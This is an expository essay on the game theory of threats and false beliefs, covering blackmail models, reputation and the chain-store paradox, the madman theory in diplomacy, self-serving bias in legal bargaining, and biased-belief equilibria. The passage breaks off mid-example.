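So far the blackmailer has threatened only people he expects to pay. Whether that is sensible depends on how much it costs him to punish those who refuse. Suppose Alice has irrevocably committed to pressing the button if Bob refuses. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so threatening him is worthwhile if her credence that he will pay is above one third. If pressing the button cost her only $50, a credence of 5% would be enough, and Bob would have to make her more than 95% sure that he would refuse in order to deter her. A blackmailer has little reason to study his victims carefully when punishing them costs so little.

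At the extreme, the blackmailer might send the same letter to a thousand people and publish the secrets of everyone who didn't pay. A false belief would not protect a victim from him. The woman who thought she would lose 30 from exposure would lose 100, while a woman with accurate beliefs would lose 40. He would not necessarily lose by punishing so many people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can make later threats more credible, and *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* argues that extortion is hard to resist when one extorter faces a large audience of possible victims.

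If the woman might meet either kind of blackmailer, whether her false belief helps her depends on how common each kind is. Suppose 30% of blackmailers threaten everyone, while the rest try to read their victims first but misread her 10% of the time. She then has a 37% chance of being threatened, so with her false belief she loses 37 on average, only slightly less than the 40 she would lose by paying. If 40% or more threatened everyone, she would do better with accurate beliefs, however well the others could read her.

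A victim with accurate beliefs can also pretend not to care. If the blackmailer believes her, he leaves her alone, just as he would if she were sincere, and if he sees through her, she can still pay him. Her expected loss is therefore 40 times the chance that he sees through her, while the sincere woman's is 100 times the chance that he misreads her. If the pretence fails half the time, the pretender's expected loss is 20. The sincere woman's is 10 if the blackmailer misreads her 10% of the time, but 30 if he misreads her 30% of the time. In general, the sincere woman does better only if he threatens her less than 40% as often as he threatens the pretender, and this is before counting the risk from the unlocked drawer. The pretender could also adopt a policy of never paying, but she would then lose the option that makes pretending so safe.

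Pretenders also make sincere people less safe. Suppose publishing costs the blackmailer 20, so that, like Alice, he will threaten anyone he thinks has more than a one-in-three chance of paying. He meets people who all seem equally indifferent to exposure. If he knows that more than a third of them are pretending, he does best to threaten them all. The pretenders pay him 40 each, and the sincere people lose 100 each when he publishes.

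To avoid this, a sincere woman would have to show her indifference in a way that pretenders didn't copy. Leaving the letters in an unlocked drawer may not work, because the true risk is the same for both women. A pretender knows how damaging the letters are and would want to lock them up, but if an unlocked drawer adds 15 to her expected losses and reliably saves her from paying 40, she should leave hers unlocked too. She may find it harder to keep her face and voice calm when somebody mentions the letters.

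## Being thought irrational

A blackmailer can profit from what his victim believes about him, just as she can profit from what he believes about her. She usually has good reason to doubt that he will carry out a threat when doing so would leave him worse off, but she may pay if she thinks he would do it anyway, out of spite or madness. He can collect the money without being spiteful, mad or mistaken about anything.

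### The chain-store paradox

He could apparently earn this reputation by punishing the first few people who refuse, so that everyone after them pays. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that the plan fails if everyone's payoffs and rationality are common knowledge. Selten imagined a chain store with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens one, the chain's owner can either start a price war or share the market. A price war hurts both of them, and she does best if the rival stays away.

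In the last town, she has no later rivals to frighten, so she will share the market, and the rival can safely open his shop. In the town before that, she knows the last rival will open whatever she does, so a price war would again be wasted. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so she never fights and every rival opens a shop. Yet Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, point out that economists who write about real industries commonly expect a price war in one market to deter rivals in others.

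Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should put a probability on every later choice in a game. Kreps and Wilson credit him with first pointing out that real rivals can't be certain of the owner's payoffs, and their own answer rests on this point. She may have lower costs than they think, or she may enjoy a fight. Kreps and Wilson showed that if rivals think there is even a very small chance that the owner is like this, an ordinary owner can have reason to fight too. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explored the same idea in models closer to real industries.

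### Two victims in turn

Their answer also works for blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens two people in turn, and the second sees what happens to the first. Each can pay him 40 or refuse, and being punished would do her 100 worth of harm. Punishing costs an ordinary blackmailer 10, but one blackmailer in five is stubborn and punishes every refusal regardless of the cost. The victims can't tell the two types apart, so each starts with a credence of 0.2 that this one is stubborn. Each will pay only if her credence that he will punish a refusal is at least 0.4, her critical risk.

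If there were only one victim, an ordinary blackmailer would have no reason to punish her. She would face a 0.2 chance of punishment and refuse. With two victims, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Only a stubborn blackmailer would punish the second victim, since there is nobody left to impress. She pays if her credence that he is stubborn is above 0.4, and she is indifferent if it is exactly 0.4.
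2. Suppose the first victim refuses. If ordinary blackmailers always punished her, the punishment would reveal nothing about his type. The second victim's credence would stay at 0.2 and she would refuse, so an ordinary blackmailer would have wasted his 10.
3. If ordinary blackmailers never punished the first victim, a punishment would prove that he was stubborn, and the second victim would pay. An ordinary blackmailer could then spend 10 to get 40, so he would want to punish after all.
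4. At equilibrium, therefore, an ordinary blackmailer punishes the first refusal with some probability x, which leaves the second victim's credence at exactly 0.4. Solving 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x) = 0.4 gives x = 0.375.
5. The second victim then pays with probability 0.25. An ordinary blackmailer expects to get 10 from her by punishing the first, which is just what it costs him, so he is willing to do it some of the time.
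6. The first victim's chance of punishment if she refuses is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375, or 0.5. This is above 0.4, so she pays.

The first victim's credence of 0.2 that the blackmailer is stubborn wouldn't have been enough by itself to make her pay. She pays because an ordinary blackmailer might imitate a stubborn one. The second victim learns nothing about his type from that payment, so her credence is still 0.2 and she refuses. An ordinary blackmailer then doesn't carry out his threat against her and ends up with 40, whereas he would have got nothing if his type had been common knowledge.

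Every credence in the example is correct given the evidence. Of 1,000 such blackmailers, 200 are stubborn and would punish the first refusal, and so would 300 of the 800 ordinary ones. So half would punish it, and 200 of those 500 are stubborn. The blackmailer knows his own type and predicts the victims correctly. If he is ordinary, the victims overestimate the chance that he is stubborn, but they have no evidence to justify a lower credence.

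With more victims, an even smaller credence is enough to make the next one pay. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, when n victims remain, the next one pays if her credence that the blackmailer is stubborn is above 0.4 to the power n. This threshold is 0.16 with two victims left, 0.064 with three, and below one in a thousand with eight. If he threatens 100 people who each begin with a credence of one in a thousand, the first 93 pay, and an ordinary blackmailer collects 3,720 without punishing anybody.

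A victim may have to pay even if she knows that the blackmailer is ordinary. Suppose there are three victims, each with a credence of 0.2, and the first refuses. An ordinary blackmailer will certainly punish her, because the next victim will pay if he does and refuse if he doesn't. So even if the first victim had secretly discovered that he was ordinary, she would do better to pay. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that the owner of the chain can deter her rivals even if they all know that she is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure that the other rivals know it.

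The argument depends on how people interpret a punishment. Kreps and Wilson assume that fighting never makes someone look less stubborn. Without that assumption there are other equilibria, including one in which a rival would take a price war as a sign of weakness, though they don't consider that equilibrium sensible.

A victim can also build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson find that if the same two people meet repeatedly, and each suspects that the other may never give in, the two play a long game of chicken. In each round, either ordinary player will probably hold out once more, because giving in would mean losing all the remaining rounds. Both may suffer losses that they could foresee from the start.

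### The madman theory

The *madman theory* applies this idea to threats of war. In his March 1959 lecture *The Political Uses of Madness*, Ellsberg considered a leader who threatens a war that would ruin his own side too. He argued that such a leader is more likely to get his way if he is "convincingly mad", and he distinguished two ways to be so (McManus, 2019, *Revisiting the Madman Theory*).

One kind of madman is unpredictable, so his opponent thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". That is enough to make the opponent give in if war would be more than a hundred times as bad as meeting the demand, as a nuclear war might well be. The other kind is predictable but has strange preferences. He may not care about the costs of war, for instance, or he may accept nothing less than total victory. The stubborn blackmailer is of this second kind. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant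 the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice.

Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war", and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He expected this threat to bring their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to Paris within two days, begging for peace. *The madness of the Madman Theory* (Ganesh, 2026) quotes a White House tape from April 1971 on which Nixon tells his envoy Henry Kissinger to say of him, "I cannot control him". Kissinger offers to imply that Nixon might use nuclear weapons, and Nixon agrees.

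This was a pretence by a man who knew what a nuclear war would mean, and it failed. McManus cites a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that found Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

### Why promises suffer

Even a convincing madman may fail, because his victim also has to believe that he will leave her alone if she pays. Let p be her credence that he will punish her if she refuses, and r her credence that he will punish her even if she pays. If the demand is still 40 and the harm 100, she expects to lose 100p if she refuses and 40 + 100r if she pays. So she should pay only if p exceeds r by more than 0.4. If p is 0.5 and r is 0.2, she expects to lose 50 by refusing and 60 by paying.

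Ellsberg's two kinds of madman differ on this point. A man who might do anything might also punish people who have paid him, so his unpredictability raises r as well as p. A man with an obsession may be quite safe once he has what he wants. McManus draws a similar distinction between leaders who seem to have extreme preferences and leaders who don't seem to weigh consequences at all. She also asks whether the madness seems to affect one issue or everything, and gives a historical case of each combination:

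| How opponents saw the leader | Mad about one issue | Mad about everything |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs consequences but has extreme preferences | Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| Doesn't decide by weighing consequences | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

McManus argues that an extreme preference about a single issue helps a leader most when he is bargaining over that issue. In 1938 other governments thought Hitler was fixated on uniting Germans in one state, so they could hope that the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, would satisfy him. He gained the territory because of their false belief about the limits of his ambition, and the following March he occupied Prague. McManus acknowledges that other factors also affected the outcomes of her four cases, so they show only that her theory is plausible.

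Tests on larger numbers of leaders are mostly unfavourable to the madman theory. LSE (2017) published an early analysis of new data on public perceptions of leaders, which found little support for the theory. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure how mad leaders seemed, and found that those who seemed mad were worse at discouraging others from starting disputes with them. In disputes already under way, a reputation for madness sometimes hurt and sometimes helped, depending on the circumstances.

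McManus thinks the harm comes from the difficulty such leaders have in making believable promises. Alternatively, journalists may be more likely to call a leader mad if he is already in a dangerous quarrel, so the reputation may be partly a result of the conflict. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who reads about a mad leader. In a survey and survey experiments described in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a notice for her seminar, McManus finds that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but makes it harder for him to commit to peace, especially if his reputation for madness is very strong.

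*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) is more favourable to the madman theory than most earlier studies. In five survey experiments, Schwartz found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries and significant disadvantages at home. These experiments isolate the effect of perceived madness better than historical comparisons do, but a survey respondent has much less to lose by defying a madman than a government does.

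### Costs at home and bluffs that fail

Seeming irrational has domestic costs because voters want competent leaders. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* argues that these costs also weaken a leader's threats abroad, because foreign governments may doubt that an unpopular leader can carry them out. Nixon kept his own attempt to seem irrational secret from the American public. In 1973 he said privately that the country would never have a madman as president, since its system throws such people out about every four years.

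Donald Trump has been more open about it. In 2017 he reportedly told his trade representative not to give South Korea a 30-day deadline for concessions, but to say, "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In 2025 he imposed high tariffs on many countries, then paused them for 90 days after businesses and the public reacted badly. He also cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% before China made any specific, substantive concession. Responsible Statecraft suggests that by backing down he may have shown he was less crazy than he wanted his adversaries to think. In Kreps and Wilson's model, one unpunished refusal proves that a threatener is ordinary.

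Commentators disagree about why Trump's threats against Iran failed in 2026. Giltner (2026), in *Trump’s Madman Diplomacy Isn’t Working on Iran*, notes that Iran was still restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in April, after Trump had threatened to destroy its civilisation. He thinks the threats weren't credible because Trump had made too many of them, the American public opposed a ground war, and the United States had used about 850 of its 3,100 Tomahawk missiles in just over four weeks.

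RSN's *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible, His Promises Are Not* argues instead that Iran had no doubt Trump was willing to use force, but didn't believe that giving in would bring any relief. In terms of the blackmail example, Giltner thinks p was too low, and RSN's article implies that r was too high. Iran would have refused in either case, so its refusal doesn't show which explanation is right.

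The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* points out that believing a threat can also provoke an opponent to attack first. The blackmail example leaves out this risk because its victims can only pay or refuse.

### When pretence is enough

Pretence can work if an ordinary person stands to gain more than he loses by doing what a madman would do. The ordinary blackmailer could imitate a stubborn one because he lost 10 by punishing the first victim and might get 40 from the second. If punishing her lost him 50 instead, the ordinary blackmailer would never do it, since he could get at most 40 in return. The first victim would then risk punishment only if the blackmailer was stubborn, a 0.2 chance, and she would refuse. Kreps and Wilson show that imitation becomes worthwhile again if the series of victims is long enough. But no series of later concessions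 could make up for a leader's losses in an all-out nuclear war, and he can't fight one just to show that he means it.

A truly stubborn blackmailer does not necessarily do better than an ordinary one. If punishing costs 10 and the victims can't tell the types apart, the stubborn one gets 40 from the first victim and then spends 10 punishing the second. He ends up with 30, while the ordinary one gets 40. If punishing costs 50, he spends it on the first victim and gets 40 from the second, so he loses 10, while the ordinary one breaks even. He does better only if the victims can see that he is stubborn, because both then pay at once and he gets 80.

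Real irrationality is therefore useful for threats that no sane person would carry out, but only if other people can recognise it, which may be difficult. In *It's a Mad World*, Zeitzoff (2026) notes that leaders care about status, grievances and their legacy as well as money and power, and that researchers find these motives harder to measure. An opponent may also struggle to tell whether a leader is irrational, has unusual desires or is pretending.

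A threat may work even if the opponent doesn't think the leader is mad. Schelling compared nuclear rivals to two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by dancing on loose gravel. Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that ordinary emotions create a similar risk, even when leaders keep full control of their weapons. A leader who feels humiliated or enraged may choose a war that he would reject when calm, and his opponent knows this. The leader can have accurate beliefs about the war and his own temper, and truthfully warn that he might lose control of himself if the crisis goes badly.

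## False beliefs in bargaining and competition

A leader can frighten an opponent by telling the truth about his own temper. But when people haggle over a price, being honest about themselves often gets them a worse deal, and someone who can't hide what she believes may do better to believe something false.

### The seller who can't keep a secret

Suppose a woman hires an agent who can't keep a secret to sell her house. She owes the bank $200,000, and the bank will repossess the house if she hasn't sold it by a certain date, so any offer above $200,000 is worth taking. If she tells the agent this, buyers will soon find out and offer hardly anything more. She may therefore tell him that she owes $250,000. Now suppose she has no agent and will negotiate for herself next month, and her face gives away everything she thinks. Would she be better off if she could make herself believe that she owed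 $250,000?

Suppose there is one buyer, and the house is equally likely to be worth any amount from $200,000 to $300,000 to him. He can tell how much the seller believes she owes. If the house is worth at least that much to him, he offers exactly that amount and she accepts. Otherwise he leaves.

1. If she knows that she owes 200, he always offers 200. She sells the house, pays off the bank and has nothing left. He gains 50 on average.
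2. If she believes that she owes 250, he buys only when the house is worth at least 250 to him, which is half the time. She then has 50 left over, so she gains 25 on average. He gains 25 on average when he buys, or 12.5 overall.

She gains 25 on average from the false belief, but it reduces their total gain from 50 to 37.5. The loss comes from cases where the house is worth between 200 and 250 to the buyer, because she turns him away even though he would pay more than she owes. If she believes she owes m, her average gain is (m − 200)(300 − m)/100, which is highest when m is 250. Believing that she owed 290 would earn her only 9, the same as believing that she owed 210. If she believed she owed more than 300, the bank would always get the house.

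The seller can't get the same result by deciding to refuse anything below 250. If she is offered 220 on the last day, she will do better to take it, and a buyer who can read her knows she will take it. If she falsely believes she owes 250, she will refuse 220 even then, because she thinks it won't cover her debt.

The buyer gains nothing just by finding out that she is wrong, because even if he has seen the bank's records, she will still accept no less than 250. He would like to show her the records, since correcting her belief may save him up to 50. She therefore has to keep her false belief even after meeting him. She also has to forget how she came to hold it. If she remembers planning to deceive herself, she will correct the figure, just as an agent who knows that owners usually exaggerate their debts by 50 will subtract 50 from whatever figure he hears.

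She could get a better price more easily by hiring someone more discreet, signing a contract that makes her pay a third party 50 if she sells for less than 250, or finding a second buyer. If two such buyers bid against each other, the price rises to the lower of their two valuations, which averages about 233, so she gains 33 without any false belief. Believing that she owed 250 would raise her gain to about 42, a much smaller improvement than with one buyer. An honest agent also becomes an advantage, because a buyer will believe him when he says that someone else has offered more.

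The gain may disappear if buyers deceive themselves too. Suppose the house is worth 300 to the buyer, each can tell the other's limit, and they split the difference between the least she will take and the most he will pay. With accurate beliefs, they agree on 250. If she thinks she owes 240, they agree on 270. If he also thinks the house is worth only 260, they agree on 250 again, but both now have a false belief that may harm them elsewhere. If each is wrong by 60 instead of 40, she won't take less than 260, he won't pay more than 240, and there is no sale.

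Like Ann and Peter, they would both do better if neither exploited the other. But self-deception is hard to punish, because a seller who has convinced herself that she owes more than she does looks just like one who really owes that much.

### Plaintiffs, defendants and failed settlements

People in a lawsuit bargain in much the same way. The least a plaintiff will accept and the most a defendant will pay depend on what each expects from a trial. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments in which they and their colleagues found that people judge a dispute in their own favour, and that this self-serving bias prevents them from settling.

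In one experiment, two people read the same 27 pages about a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One plays the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They have half an hour to agree on a payment, and each loses $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that they fail to agree. If they never agree, the driver pays the amount a judge chose after reading the same material. That amount was $30,560, but neither player knows this. These sums are in experimental dollars, and in one version 10,000 of them were worth one real dollar, according to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006).

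Before bargaining, each participant guessed what the judge had awarded and got a small reward for being close. Participants knew the other side wouldn't see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate (Landeo, 2014, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*). Even so, the plaintiffs' guesses in the earlier experiments were almost twice as high as the defendants' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*).

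Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much less likely to settle. A stubborn person might both guess high and refuse to compromise, so this alone doesn't prove that the bias prevented settlement. In an experiment published in 1995, the researchers therefore told some participants which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. Landeo reports that those who knew their side while reading disagreed more about the case, took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

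Babcock and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They recruited 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their grades, and asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

| | Usual instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
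| Average number of five-minute rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Across both groups, the average difference between the two guesses was $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't. In other experiments, Babcock and colleagues had simply told people about the bias, which made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

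The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found that people settled less often if they knew their side before reading the case. But the difference was much smaller than in the original, and in their statistical analysis they assigned most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They attribute that statistical result to the smaller effect they found in a tightly controlled laboratory, and still consider the replication successful.

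Evidence from real negotiations supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In a Pennsylvania study, teachers' unions and school boards said which other districts were comparable to their own. Negotiations failed more often where their answers were self-serving. Autor notes that the two sides may have chosen their answers for tactical reasons, and that something else could have caused both the disagreements and the strikes.

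A pair that never settled paid $50,000 in fees between them, more than the judge's award. So these experiments give a good idea of how much biased beliefs can cost. They provide less evidence about whether a biased plaintiff who does settle gets a better deal, as the house seller hoped to.

### How much optimism survives

Bar-Gill (2002), in *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism*, weighs the better settlement terms that optimism can bring against the settlements it prevents. He assumes that any settlement is at the midpoint between the least the plaintiff will take and the most the defendant will pay. Suppose the award would be 100, the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 50%, and a trial would cost each side 15.

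1. If both have accurate beliefs, the plaintiff expects 50 − 15, or 35, from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose 50 + 15, or 65. They settle at 50.
2. If the plaintiff thinks her chance is 60%, she won't accept less than 45. They settle at 55, so her error has earned her 5.
3. If each side thinks its own chance is 60%, the plaintiff wants at least 45 and the defendant will pay at most 55. They settle at 50 again.
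4. If each side thinks its own chance is 70%, the plaintiff wants at least 55 and the defendant will pay at most 45. They go to trial, and each does 15 worse on average than by settling at 50.

The litigants settle as long as their two errors add up to no more than their combined legal costs divided by the award, which here is 30/100, or 30 percentage points. Extra optimism improves a litigant's terms up to this limit, but beyond it the two sides don't settle.

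If everyone is too optimistic by 15 points, the two sides' errors add up to exactly 30. Someone more optimistic than that would always end up in court, while someone less optimistic would settle on worse terms. So this degree of optimism can persist once everyone has it, even though nobody benefits, because they all settle at 50, as they would with accurate beliefs. The least the plaintiff will take now equals the most the defendant will pay, so any further disagreement about the case, even an honest one, sends them to trial.

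In Bar-Gill's model, a lawyer whose outlook earns him less than average loses clients, while a successful one trains younger lawyers, who pick up his outlook along with his methods. The model doesn't assume that lawyers choose to be optimistic, and none of them ever discovers his own bias. Bar-Gill also mentions a different explanation, in which optimists do badly on average but take bigger risks, so a few lucky ones do better than everybody else.

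How much optimism can persist depends on the rule for legal costs. The example uses the American rule, under which each side usually pays its own. Under the British rule the loser pays for both sides, so more depends on who wins, and the same optimism drives the two sides further apart. The limit falls to 30/130, or about 23 points, and the optimism that can persist falls from 15 points to about 12. Legal economists have generally favoured the American rule because it leaves more room to settle. Bar-Gill argues that this advantage is smaller than it looks, because the rule also encourages more optimism.

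A litigant's optimism can do damage before there is a lawsuit. In a model Landeo built with two colleagues, a company that overrates its chances in court spends less on preventing accidents and so causes more of them. The company's mistake is similar to that of the blackmail victim who left her letters in an unlocked drawer, but it hurts other people.

### Biased-belief equilibrium

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, extend this kind of analysis to two-player games in general. They give each player a rule that turns what the other player is really doing into what she believes he is doing. With accurate beliefs the two are the same, but the rule may also exaggerate, or give the same answer whatever he does. A *biased-belief equilibrium* has to meet two conditions:

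1. Each player's action is a best reply to what she believes the other is doing, even if she is wrong.
2. Neither player would get a higher real payoff with a different rule, once both had adjusted to the change.

The full definition adds technical restrictions. For example, if he does more of something, she mustn't think he is doing less of it.

The main example is a *Cournot game*, in which two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make, from 0 to 1. Production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus the firms' combined output. If a firm expects its rival to make q, its best reply is to make (1 − q)/2.

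If both firms have accurate beliefs, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. Suppose instead that one firm always believes its rival will produce nothing. It produces 1/2, as a monopolist would. Its rival anticipates this and produces only 1/4, because a higher output would lower the price too much. The price falls to 1/4, and the deluded firm earns 1/8, up from 1/9. The table shows the first firm's earnings, then the second's.

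| | Second firm has accurate beliefs | Second firm believes the first makes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First firm has accurate beliefs | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| First firm believes the second makes nothing | 1/8, 1/16 | 0, 0 |

If both firms are deluded, each produces 1/2, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. So being deluded helps a firm if its rival sees clearly, but hurts it if its rival is also deluded.

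Two accurate firms are therefore not in a biased-belief equilibrium, because either would gain from the delusion. A deluded firm and an accurate firm are in equilibrium, because the accurate firm can't do better against a rival that will produce 1/2 regardless, and the deluded firm can't do better against a rival that always adjusts. Heller and Winter prove that every game they consider has a biased-belief equilibrium with one stubborn player and one accurate player.

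The deluded firm's belief has to stay fixed. If the firm noticed that its rival was producing only 1/4, it would want to cut its own output to 3/8 and earn about 0.141 instead of 1/8. But a rival that expected this would no longer keep its output down to 1/4. The house seller had the same problem on the last day, when she would have taken 220 if she had known what she owed.

The false belief also helps only if the rival notices it and responds. If the rival wrongly expects the deluded firm to make the usual 1/3, it makes 1/3 itself. The price is then 1/6, and the deluded firm earns 1/12, less than it would have earned with accurate beliefs.

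A firm can protect itself from a deluded rival by holding a fixed belief about how much the rival makes. If it believes that the rival makes 1/3, whatever the evidence, it will always make 1/3 itself. A rival that makes 1/2 will then earn 1/12, and would do better to make 1/3 as well. If both firms hold this fixed belief, each makes 1/3 and earns 1/9, and neither would gain from a different belief. Heller and Winter show that any Nash equilibrium can be sustained in this way. Each firm's belief is true, but the firm would keep it even if it became false, so it is doubtful whether the belief is based on evidence.

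### Which errors pay

In zero-sum games, distorting beliefs cannot change the players' equilibrium payoffs, because either player could go back to accurate beliefs and secure her usual payoff.

Distorted beliefs about the other player also make no difference to the outcome if either player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is better than her other options whatever the other player does. In the ordinary Prisoners' Dilemma, Ann confesses whatever she thinks Peter will do, so an error about Peter can't help either of them. An error about the gang's vote is different because it concerns the penalty for confessing, and so changes how she ranks her options.

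In most other games, errors can matter, and Heller and Winter find that the useful ones are usually wishful. A player thinks *wishfully* if she believes her opponent is doing something better for her than he really is. The deluded firm in the Cournot game thinks wishfully because it believes its rival is making nothing, which is what it would like. This belief leads the rival to make less and so earn less.

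When two firms compete on price, one firm's wishful thinking can raise both firms' profits. Suppose a street has a shop at each end and customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys one item from the shop that is cheaper after counting the trouble of the walk, and walking the whole street is as bad as paying 10. The goods cost the shops nothing. With accurate beliefs, each shop charges 10, gets half the customers and earns 5 per customer on the street. If one shop always believes that the other charges 20, it charges 15. The other sees this and charges 12.50. The deluded shop now has only 37.5% of the customers, but it earns about 5.6 per customer on the street, and its rival earns 7.8. Both gains come from the higher prices customers pay.

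The two games differ in how each player responds to the other. A shop charges more if it expects its rival to charge more, while a firm in the Cournot game produces less if it expects its rival to produce more. Heller and Winter therefore predict that people will more easily reach outcomes that are good for both players in games like the one with the shops. They cite an experiment by Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens that found more cooperation in games of this kind.

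Pessimism helps in a less common kind of game, where one player tries harder when the opponent does and the other eases off. A contest between a favourite and an underdog is often like this. If the favourite overestimates how hard the underdog is trying, she tries harder, which discourages him and leaves her better off. If the underdog overestimates how hard the favourite is trying, he eases off, and then she can relax, which improves his chances.

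A different kind of pessimism can help a buyer. In Easley and Ghosh's *Playing Dumb Can be Smart*, a seller decides whether to offer a good product, which costs more to make, or a bad one. The buyer can't tell them apart, but gets a report that is more likely to be favourable if the product is good. Suppose she gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so she will buy only if she thinks the product is at least 50% likely to be good. In one equilibrium, the seller makes good products just often enough for a favourable report to raise her estimate to exactly 50%. If her beliefs are accurate, she gains nothing on average by buying.

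Now suppose the buyer is suspicious of favourable reports, and believes a product with one has a 50% chance of being good when the chance is really 60%. To keep her as a customer, the seller has to make good products more often, until 60% of the products with favourable reports are good. Each purchase then brings her 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, on average. The seller earns the same as before, because at equilibrium he earns as much from good products as from bad ones.

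The gain depends on the seller taking the buyer's suspicion into account when choosing quality. If quality were already fixed, her mistake could only lead her to turn down products worth buying. Easley and Ghosh don't claim that this is why people have such biases, and they say that claim would be very hard to test.

### How far an error can spread

In Heller and Winter's model, as in Bar-Gill's, people may pick up distorted beliefs by copying whoever is doing well, rather than by choosing them. They imagine a large population for each role in a game. Newcomers adopt a mentor's beliefs, and successful people attract more newcomers. The test of stability comes from a 2007 study of the evolution of preferences by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. A population with one set of beliefs is stable if a few people with different beliefs can't do better than those around them once everyone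 has adjusted.

With the Cournot payoffs, a false belief can spread even though it leaves every firm worse off. Suppose firms meet in random pairs. Some believe that any rival will produce nothing, and the others have accurate beliefs and can recognise the deluded ones. When delusion is rare, a deluded firm nearly always meets an accurate one and earns 1/8, while accurate firms mostly meet each other and earn 1/9. So other firms copy the deluded ones. As delusion spreads, deluded firms meet each other more often, and they earn nothing when they do. If these are the only two kinds of firm, delusion stops spreading when 2 firms in 11 have it. Both kinds then earn about 0.102 on average, 8% less than every firm earned before delusion appeared.

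Selection of this kind depends on how often others notice an error. Suppose nearly all firms have accurate beliefs, but they recognise a deluded rival only some of the time and otherwise produce the usual 1/3. A firm that believes its rivals produce nothing earns 1/8 when they recognise its error and 1/12 when they don't, so on average it earns more than the usual 1/9 only if they recognise the error more than two thirds of the time.

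A smaller error can survive even if rivals recognise it less often. If rivals recognise a firm's false belief half the time, the firm can still gain by believing that they make 2/9 instead of 1/3. It then makes 7/18 and earns about 0.113 on average, compared with 0.111 for an accurate firm. This gain is only about 2%, so even a small loss from acting on the same belief elsewhere could cancel it. When Heller and Winter allow for imperfect recognition in their model, all their results hold if recognition is nearly certain, but only some hold if it is unlikely.

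A profitable error may also be hard to unlearn. People usually correct a belief when acting on it goes badly, but the deluded firm earns more than its accurate competitors, so it has no reason to reconsider. Heller and Winter suggest that influences such as slanted newspapers, an ideology or a narcissistic personality could keep a useful bias in place. Other people can also see many of these influences and so predict how the biased person will behave.

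### Whether people believe their own errors

Clear cases are hard to find outside the laboratory. Heller and Winter suggest that the Bush administration's confidence that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction may have been a strategic distortion, but they acknowledge other interpretations. Outsiders cannot easily check what members of the administration privately believed, and a bluffing government will express as much confidence as a sincere one.

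Experimenters can pay people to reveal their real expectations. Heller and Winter cite an experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang in which players predicted what their opponents would do. The players' predictions were systematically biased and less accurate than those of people who only watched. The students in the motorcycle case also gave biased guesses, even though they were rewarded for accuracy and had nobody to impress. The reward in that 1995 experiment was only a dollar, but an insincere guess would have gained them nothing.

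Yet people can behave as if they had a false belief when they don't. In an auction for something that is worth the same to every bidder, such as the right to drill for oil in a particular place, the winner usually has the highest estimate of its value, and that estimate is probably too high. Bidders who forget this pay too much, which economists call the *winner's curse*. Cohen and Li (2026) note in *Cursed Rationalizability* that construction managers with real bidding experience did no better than students in laboratory tests.

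One possible explanation is that such bidders falsely believe their rivals' bids have nothing to do with what those rivals know. Cohen and Li describe a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues that tested this by having people bid against computers that copied the bidders' own past bids. It is hard for people to be mistaken about how they themselves use information, so a false belief about rivals can't easily explain errors made against these computers. The experiment found evidence against the explanation.

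Cohen and Li treat the mistake as a failure to combine two true beliefs. In their example, a project is sound with probability 3/4, and an expert joins only if it is sound. A newcomer must decide whether to join without knowing whether the expert has. If she joins, she gains 1 if the expert has also joined. If he hasn't, she loses 1 when the project is sound and 5 when it isn't.

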